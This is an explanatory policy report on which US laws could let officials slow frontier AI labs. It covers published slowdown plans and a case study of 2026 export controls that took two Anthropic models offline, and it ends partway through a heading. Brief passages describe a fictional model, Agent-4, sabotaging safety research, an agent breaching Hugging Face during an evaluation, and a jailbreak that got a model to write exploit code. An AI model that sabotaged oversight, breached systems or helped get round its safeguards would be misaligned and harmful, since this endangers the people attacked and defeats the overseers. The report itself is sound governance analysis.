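# US legal powers to slow down frontier AI companies

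## What the government would have to order, and where its power comes from

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are private companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Congress has never passed a law specifically to let the federal government halt their training. An official who wants to slow them down must either use a law written for another purpose, such as controlling exports or supplying the military, or ask Congress for a new one.

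Congress has so far introduced bills to slow frontier AI but passed none. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes House and Senate bills from September 2026 that would pause work on the most advanced systems; both went to committee. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Republicans still hold the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. For now, officials would have to rely on existing statutes.

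### What an order could stop

A slowdown order is any binding government instruction that halts, caps or delays a lab's training, internal use or public release of models. It could target those activities directly or restrict the supply of chips and electricity. The government could restrict one of these without the others, so a "pause" need not stop all of them.

A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further, and it can occupy a large cluster of chips for months. Halting a run delays the next model but doesn't affect the lab's finished models, which staff keep using and customers keep paying for. The wording of an order also matters, because labs often keep adjusting a model after its main run ends. The House bill that The Standard describes would bar training covered systems from scratch, modifying them, and fine-tuning them (a shorter round of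 extra training).

Internal use is harder to see from outside. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect labs to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, for high-value work such as automating AI research. They also think competition may lead labs to cut back on outside release. If they are right, a ban on release alone could miss a model's most important use. It might also free up computing power for that use, since chips that aren't serving customers can do research instead.

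Much regulation takes effect on "deployment", or when a company places a system on the market, so it may not cover a model the company never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this gap to product law, under which a company's duties begin when it sells its product.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026 that would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, seems on its face not to cover the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released, but the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents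 during structured testing.

Release, which means making a model available to people outside the company, is the easiest target to police because everyone can see it. A lab that serves a model over the internet keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can switch the service off. But an order against publishing the weights has to arrive before the lab publishes them, because the lab can't take them back afterward. Weights are software, and as Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D*, anyone can copy them and pass them on.

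AI development depends on chips and electricity. Blocking new supplies would limit the size of future training runs, but labs could keep training on the clusters they already have. Cutting the power to a working data centre would be a much blunter measure, since it would stop research, training and service to customers alike.

The choice of target also changes the constitutional risk. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech does not cover hardware and probably does not cover model weights, but probably does cover training algorithms. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or model output counts as speech. If courts did treat a model or its outputs as speech, an order against release would be a prior restraint, meaning a government act that blocks speech before it happens. Courts allow some licensing schemes for speech, provided that the standards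 are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. An outright moratorium would be closer to the kind of restraint that courts presume unconstitutional.

### Where a president's authority comes from

A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to direct a private company. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because he had neither. *The White House*, a 2024 chapter from the think tank Center for American Progress on the president's options for AI, claims that the president has an inherent constitutional power to protect the country from immediate threats. But its example is military or humanitarian action to prevent imminent loss of life or damage to property. Halting a company's training for several months based on a forecast of what the model might do is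 very different, so in practice an official needs a statute to order it.

An executive order does not supply missing legal authority. It is an instruction from the president to the agencies he runs, and any force it has over a company comes from the law the agency then applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful models report on their training and safety tests. This could bind companies because the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for the national defense, already allowed him to demand information from them. The order also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to draw up AI standards, but Mark and Scher point out that the institute is not a regulator and has no power to enforce them.

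President Trump's orders have the same limits. His December 2025 order targeted state AI laws, but it repeals none of them and only directs agencies to act, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in its briefing *March 2026*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to harden government systems and, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, otherwise relies on voluntary arrangements.

A declaration of national emergency does more, but it also does not order anyone to do anything by itself. It is a formal proclamation that activates emergency powers that Congress has written into other statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president must specify which of these powers he intends to use, and the emergency ends after a year unless he renews it.

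The Administrative Procedure Act governs how federal agencies make binding rules, and it lets courts throw out rules that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. The ordinary process is slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a significant draft rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. That adds up to seven or eight months if both reviews run to the limit, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", and a federal appeals court accepted that justification for a security rule on pilots' licences issued in 2003, more than a year after the attacks of September 2001. Rules on military or foreign affairs are also exempt from the comment stage, which gives officials who want to act quickly a reason to look first at national security law.

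Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow the EPA to restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a federal system for approving AI models, in a field that drew over $100 billion of private investment in 2024. They conclude that Congress must act before any agency can restrict open weights or online access to models. Their argument is strongest against a national scheme and presumably weaker against an order about a single model under a statute that plainly covers the conduct.

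A lab that objects would ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a government action while the lawsuit against it continues. If the judge granted one, the lab could resume training long before any court decided whether the slowdown order was lawful. The Center for American Progress reports that three federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's order that government contractors require their staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19. One of those courts cited the major questions doctrine, so courts can use the doctrine to block a president's own order as well as an agency's rule.

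### The 2024 survey of existing powers

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, has the most useful list of candidate statutes. The researchers defined "AI Oversight" as a regime that tracks and licenses the hardware for frontier models and the creation of those models, and also licenses their dissemination. They concluded that the government could not build such a regime without new legislation. They reviewed eleven groups of existing powers in descending order of relevance, and deliberately included some that were unlikely to work.

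| Rank | Power | What it lets the government do | Likelihood of use for oversight, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Put some contracts ahead of others, allocate resources, demand information | Information-gathering already in use; the rest reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export Administration Regulations | Require a licence to export listed goods, software or data | Already in use; likely to go further |
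| 3 | Emergency powers | Block dealings with a foreign element; seize or close certain electronic devices | Foreign dealings: already in use. Devices: unlikely |
| 4 | Federal funding conditions | Attach safety terms to contracts and perhaps grants | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | Federal Trade Commission powers | Pursue unfair or deceptive practices; study an industry | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
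| 6 | Foreign investment review | Stop or unwind foreign investments in US firms | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 7 | Atomic Energy Act | Restrict nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
| 8 | Copyright law | Penalize training on protected works | Unlikely directly; could help |
| 9 | Antitrust law | Shelter safety agreements between labs | Unlikely directly; could help |
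| 10 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Sue to stop knowing assistance to weapons-makers | Unlikely |
| 11 | Federal Select Agent Program | Control access to dangerous pathogens and toxins | Unlikely |

The right-hand column gives Bullock and colleagues' estimates of how likely officials were to use each power. They declined to estimate whether a power would survive a lawsuit, since that would depend too much on the details. They ranked the DPA first, but they called using its contract and allocation powers to restrain AI development "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thought it unlikely. Mark and Scher go further, reading the act as a tool for increasing supply and considering it too risky in court to support limits on models. Bullock and colleagues found that kind of argument unconvincing, at least against the 2023 reporting rules, and nobody tested it in court before the order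 behind those rules was repealed.

The survey's definition of oversight also has gaps. It covers hardware, creation and dissemination, which correspond to chips, training runs and release. The survey has no separate heading for a lab's internal use of a finished model, which falls somewhere between creation and dissemination, or for electricity.

Bullock and colleagues' "no" was about a comprehensive licensing regime for the whole industry. A slowdown order can be much smaller, covering one model at one company for a few months, so a statute might authorize it even if that statute could never support industry-wide licensing.

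The survey predates any attempt to use these laws against a frontier lab. Up to 2024 the government had mostly used them on AI to restrict chip exports and collect information. In 2026 officials first used or threatened to use some of them against a frontier lab, most directly in a June order against Anthropic under export-control law. By August speakers at a technology policy conference were describing export controls as a way to put pressure on AI companies, as Miller (2026) reported in *US federal, state officials fighting AI cyber threats with existing laws*. Executive Order 14409, also issued in June, ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard. An administration can therefore reject licensing as a policy and still use a statute that has much the same effect on one company.

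### What to ask of each power

Whether any of these powers could slow a lab in practice depends on what the power covers, how quickly it takes effect, what consequences a lab would face for defying it, and how long it can last.

A legal power's reach depends mostly on the statute's wording. An export law, for instance, applies only when something crosses a border or passes to a foreign national, and a training run in a domestic data centre may involve neither.

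Some legal powers work much faster than others, even within one agency. The Commerce Department can send a single company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a specific activity now needs an export licence. Bullock and colleagues cite the letter that Nvidia, the chipmaker, received in August 2022, which immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Ordinary rulemaking could take most of a year to do the same.

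Whether a lab obeys an order while challenging it in court depends on how much it would lose by defying it. Contract conditions are weak because a company can escape them by giving up federal money. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast. It applies to systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. At the maximum penalty, a company whose system earned just that much would owe the full $500 million after 25 days. A lab with much larger revenue might choose to pay the fine rather than obey.

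An order to slow down could end because the president doesn't renew the underlying emergency after a year, a court blocks the order, a new president revokes it, or the power behind it reaches its sunset, the date on which a statutory power expires unless Congress renews it. The Defense Production Act has a sunset, and Congress has had to renew the act many times since 1950. If a power lapses or a court suspends it after a few weeks, a lab in the middle of a training run lasting several months loses only those weeks.

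## What published slowdown plans expect the government to do

How much power the government needs depends on the purpose of the slowdown. Published plans differ widely on this, and the slowdowns they describe last from a few months to about ten years. The best-known plan names the law the government would use, but it assumes that the companies won't fight it.

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In October 2027 the scenario splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors prefer slowing to racing, but they present the slowdown as a forecast and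 don't endorse many of its choices.

In *AI 2027*, a leak triggers the slowdown. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower sends the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the White House expands its existing defense contract with OpenBrain. The new terms create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The contract gives the officials their votes, and no agency uses a statute to order the slowdown.

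The slowdown in AI 2027 is milder than a halt. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first and shuts it down only after researchers catch its copies contradicting each other. The replacement model speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and a successor reaches 200-fold by February 2028. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the race ending.

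By November, OpenBrain is losing its lead over DeepCent because of its caution. The president negotiates with the other American companies, then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The president uses the act against OpenBrain's American competitors, not OpenBrain itself, so that OpenBrain can remain cautious without losing its lead.

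In a note to this passage, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the takeover is legally possible because the companies' leaders cooperate. The leaders don't sue, and they accept token payments for the chips instead of "astronomically high" ones. In return, they and much of their staff join the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in an earlier note, on a contingency plan to hand the same data centres to OpenBrain, that resistance from the chief executives would make the handover "a huge political and legal nightmare".

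Chief executives might not be able to make this transfer even if they were willing. *AI 2027* puts the cost of the world's active AI hardware at about $1 trillion in 2026, so the 30% of it that changes hands would be worth roughly $300 billion at that price. Shareholders who got only a token payment for that hardware would have reason to sue, as would a cloud company that owned chips a lab was renting.

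A narrowly worded order, such as one covering only external deployment or giant new training runs, would miss much of what OpenBrain does in the story. The company uses Agent-4 only internally, and by June 2027 it has chosen almost continuous further training over new giant training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute has the same problem, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment but counted only external deployment.

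### Plans that ask for years

Some plans need far more than four months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by political will and the time it allows for work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years for this work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.

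According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgments. Plan A differs from Plan D in having an enforced international agreement as well as more time, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure the effect of the extra time alone.

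Plan B relies most directly on US law. A lead is the time a developer can spend on safety before a competitor catches up, and the US can use a national lead for safety only if American labs don't use the time to overtake each other. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, close to Greenblatt's range for one company's lead. If officials stopped only the leading lab for a year, another American lab would probably catch up before the year ended. Plan B must therefore cover every American lab near the frontier. It also requires China to be at least a year behind, but in *AI 2027* China is two months behind.

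The AI Futures Project has since written a plan that it does recommend, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by a decade. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a co-author of *AI 2027* explains that the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Semafor describes the same plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. These descriptions would lead to quite different orders, because a ban on runaway self-improvement might let labs keep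 training many kinds of model, while a pause in frontier research would stop most of what they do.

A deal with Beijing would bind the US government, but officials would still need authority under domestic law to make an American lab comply.

### Requests for the option to slow down

Lab employees have made a less definite request. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark's newsletter.

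Some coverage made the statement sound stronger than it was. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported that the signatories had "begged" the government to slow AI down, but in the passage it quotes, they say only that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools to do so don't exist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signatories argue that no single company or country can slow down alone. They ask for coordination and leave open whether governments should eventually compel a lab that refuses.

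The companies have taken similar positions. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI endorsed the July statement as a company. In the text Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company says AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that OpenAI hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. These statements are useful evidence that the labs might cooperate, but supporting an option commits them to little until an official tries to use it.

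The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that deliberately paced automated research could still improve AI much faster than today. It proposes 23 preparatory measures intended to be worth having even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.

The plans leave the law vague for different reasons. Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to predict events, and they promised policy recommendations later. They picked a specific type of contract for OpenBrain "for the sake of concreteness" but say they aren't at all confident in the choice. The signatories of the July statement think the necessary governance tools still have to be developed.

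*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a think tank's article in Noahpinion, says the benefits of pacing may not outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. It also aims to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The slowdown in *AI 2027* concentrates power in this way, leaving one company with half the world's AI computing power.

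### Agreed and compelled slowdowns

A slowdown is compelled if the law lets officials punish a lab for refusing. An agreed slowdown depends on the lab's consent, although a contract can make backing out expensive. The November takeover in *AI 2027* combines the two. The president issues a legal order, which stands only because the companies have agreed not to contest it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if everyone cooperated but loses out if it cooperates alone. A lab in that position might welcome a slowdown order that also covers its rivals but fight one that covers only itself.

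Labs have sometimes paused without an order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. But a lab that pauses to deal with its own accident hasn't shown that it would stay paused for a year while its competitors carried on.

Whether a company consents also depends on its position in the race. In July 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, the trailing companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support. Four months later, those companies are well behind, and they agree to the takeover under a deal that offers them a place in the leading project. The scenario does not show whether a leading company with the president's support would accept an order to stop.

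The government might also gain influence over AI companies by owning shares in them. Transformer reported in June 2026 that senior officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that Altman had suggested OpenAI might give up shares voluntarily. A stake could give officials a say in a lab's decisions, as the Oversight Committee does in the scenario, but a small one wouldn't let them overrule its management.

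| Plan | What it would slow | Duration | Instrument | Whose agreement it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: the leader | Internal use of Agent-4, after a leaked safety memo | About four months' delay | Amended defense contract | OpenBrain's leaders and officials on the committee |
| *AI 2027*: its rivals | Advanced AI projects at five companies, once the leader needs protection | No end date | Defense Production Act | The five companies' leaders |
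| Greenblatt: Plan A | The overall pace of AI development | 10 years | International cooperation | Several governments |
| Greenblatt: Plan B | American labs, while they are ahead | 1–3 years | Action by the US government | The US government |
| Greenblatt: Plan C | The leading company's own work | 2–9 months | The company's own decision | The leading company |
| AI Futures Project: *AI 2040* | Runaway self-improvement | About 10 years, to 2040 | Joint regulatory regime with China | The US and Chinese governments |
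| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI development, if it becomes necessary | Not set | Tools still to be developed | Governments and labs |

### What the plans assume about speed, duration and reach

*AI 2027* assumes that the government can act within weeks. In its scenario, a memo leaks in October 2027 and the president has used the Defense Production Act by the end of November. Ordinary rulemaking takes seven or eight months, so a rule proposed that October would not be ready until May or June 2028, after superintelligence arrives in the scenario's slowdown ending. A private letter to a company or a presidential order under an existing statute could arrive in time, if the statute covers what the lab is doing.

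Short delays would also matter more than they do today. At Agent-4's peak, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so if officials spent two weeks drafting an order, the company would meanwhile make progress that used to take two years. That pace is a forecast, and a later scenario from the same team moves the default arrival of superintelligence to 2030. If the later date is closer to the truth, Congress has time to pass a law before the emergency instead of during it.

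The scenario is less consistent about the courts. In a note to an earlier part of the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Congress and the courts don't step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. But in the note on the November takeover, they count the absence of lawsuits among the things that make the takeover possible. The second note is the more realistic guide for an official, because a lab that sued could ask for a preliminary injunction.

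The limit on how long an order can last is a bigger problem for the longer plans. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so a slowdown that relied on one would need two renewals to last three years, the upper end of Greenblatt's Plan B. That could fit within one presidential term. A slowdown from 2030 to 2040 would need nine renewals and span at least two presidential elections, and any president in that period could end it by not renewing the emergency. A ten-year plan therefore needs a statute or treaty that later presidents can't drop as easily, though they would still have to enforce it.

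Most of the plans also require the government to reach every important lab at about the same time. In *AI 2027*, it uses the contract to cover OpenBrain and the Defense Production Act to cover five of OpenBrain's rivals, and each depends on a separate negotiation. A government without those agreements would have to find one power that covers all six companies, or use several powers and defend each of them in court.

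Even that would leave a lot of computing power outside the order. In the scenario, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain ends up with 50%. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the other 20%, twice DeepCent's share, is in small clusters, in critical use or otherwise too hard to bring together. Most of it would be hard to use for one large training run, but an order addressed only to the six biggest companies wouldn't stop anyone from trying.

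## Taking a released model offline with export controls

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models without the company's consent, which most slowdown plans rely on. Anthropic complied within hours by switching off both models worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. The controls lasted two and a half weeks and restricted who could use the models, but did not restrict training.

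### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

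A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary about the jailbreak. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, says that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

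Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model anywhere or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the text that News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces from Bloomberg. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), whose authors represented a customer that sued over the order.

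Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the order a misunderstanding and warned that the same standard, applied to every lab, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It repeated the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute.

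Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and access came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline until after he lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1.

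In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

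### The legal route

Commerce did not publish its letter, so lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) as the most likely authority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reached the same conclusion on June 15. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, confirming that Lutnick had relied on ECRA. He cited specific provisions but gave no evidence to justify using them.

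ECRA is the Commerce Department's main authority over exports of civilian technology with military uses. The department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on one provision from the statute and one from the regulations.

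Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence, but only if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the items will end up in "military-intelligence" use in China, Russia or a few other countries.

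BIS gave Anthropic this notice in an is-informed letter, as it had done with Nvidia in 2022. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval, which is how the government could act only three days after a model came out.

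The controls also cover releases to foreigners inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague there, the law treats it as an export to Canada. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so green-card holders could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

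### Is answering a query an export?

Lawyers question whether the regulations cover an AI model and whether letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it. The order is valid as written only if both are true.

The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is required. A Biden-era rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. BIS could fix this weakness in its case by publishing a technical definition of the models it wants to control. Mayer Brown suggests using the regulations' temporary category for newly controlled items.

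The second question is harder for the government. Sending the weights abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, but a Fable 5 user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the provider's servers. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and they were still on BIS's website when the letter went out.

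The House also seems to have thought existing law didn't cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have much less purpose if BIS already had this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' capabilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what the model does, giving someone access to it starts to look like a slow way of handing over the technology.

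Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to working backwards from object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) to human-readable source code. This is difficult but possible, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. BIS also said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to a technology is not a release of it. On that reasoning, the possibility of distillation wouldn't turn every conversation with Fable 5 into an export.

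Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that individual answers are the export. Working code for a cyberattack could count as information necessary to develop hacking tools that the regulations already cover. That might justify stopping Fable 5 from giving such code to foreigners, but it wouldn't by itself justify barring a French user who wants help with a spreadsheet. To justify a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the two kinds of request, which the company disputed.

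Anthropic could also have pointed to an exception for software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible way to avoid the controls, but it fits awkwardly with the argument about access. If users never receive the model when they query it, it is hard to say that Anthropic has distributed the model to the public.

Export controls therefore have a fairly strong legal basis when they cover a model's weights, but not when they cover ordinary use of the model. A court could uphold the controls on weights and strike down those on use, which would leave officials with a power that barely affects a lab's customers.

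### Does a cyber risk fit the grounds?

Before the letter became public, Just Security's lawyers noted that Commerce usually bases is-informed letters on the risk that exports will help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. That ground would have been a poor fit for a jailbreak that finds software bugs. Military intelligence is a better ground, because foreign intelligence services could use a model like Mythos 5 to break into computers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis.

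The difficulty is that Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world, including British and Canadian users, while the military-intelligence rule, as published by BIS, covers only Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and certain other listed countries. Officials could argue that only a worldwide ban would work, because a Chinese agency can pose as a British customer. But Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying the rule this broadly, and the letter contained no explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

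Lutnick's use of the emerging-technology provision may have created another weakness. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say ECRA requires before the department identifies a technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence the department had and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later answered that is-informed letters don't need an interagency review. That addresses BIS's usual procedure, but it doesn't settle whether the statute requires more when Commerce also relies on the emerging-technology provision.

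### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. They lost access because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners and had very little time to find a way. A company with working nationality checks could have cut off its foreign users and kept serving the rest.

Such checks would be difficult to build. Many businesses connect their own software to a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig notes that foreign employees and contractors, and automated agents working on their behalf, can then reach the model indirectly. The lab would have to know who was behind each request, or make its customers find out. Lutnick's June 26 letter avoided this problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff.

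The next order may not have the same effect. Labs now have a strong reason to learn their users' nationalities, because a lab that knows them could cut off only foreign nationals. It would lose its foreign revenue, which could be large, but Americans inside and outside the company could keep using the model.

### Penalties and the lawsuit

Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Willfully violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 for each violation, or twice the value of the transaction.

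No court has said how to count violations for an AI model, but if each foreign user counted as one violation, the fines for just 67 users would exceed $20 million, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for a day of defiance. The prison terms matter more for a very rich company, since executives can't treat the risk of prison as a business expense.

ECRA also limits what a company can argue in court. Its section on administrative procedure, Section 4821 in the U.S. Code, exempts most of Commerce's actions under the statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A lab therefore can't bring the usual claims that an agency skipped public comment or acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that Commerce went beyond the power Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but those claims are generally harder to win.

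An Anthropic customer sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA.

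The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The court never decided whether using a model remotely is an export, so Commerce can make the same argument again.

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. It had filed confidentially to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A company in that position has a lot to lose from a long fight with the government, even if it thinks it would win.

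### The dispute over the order

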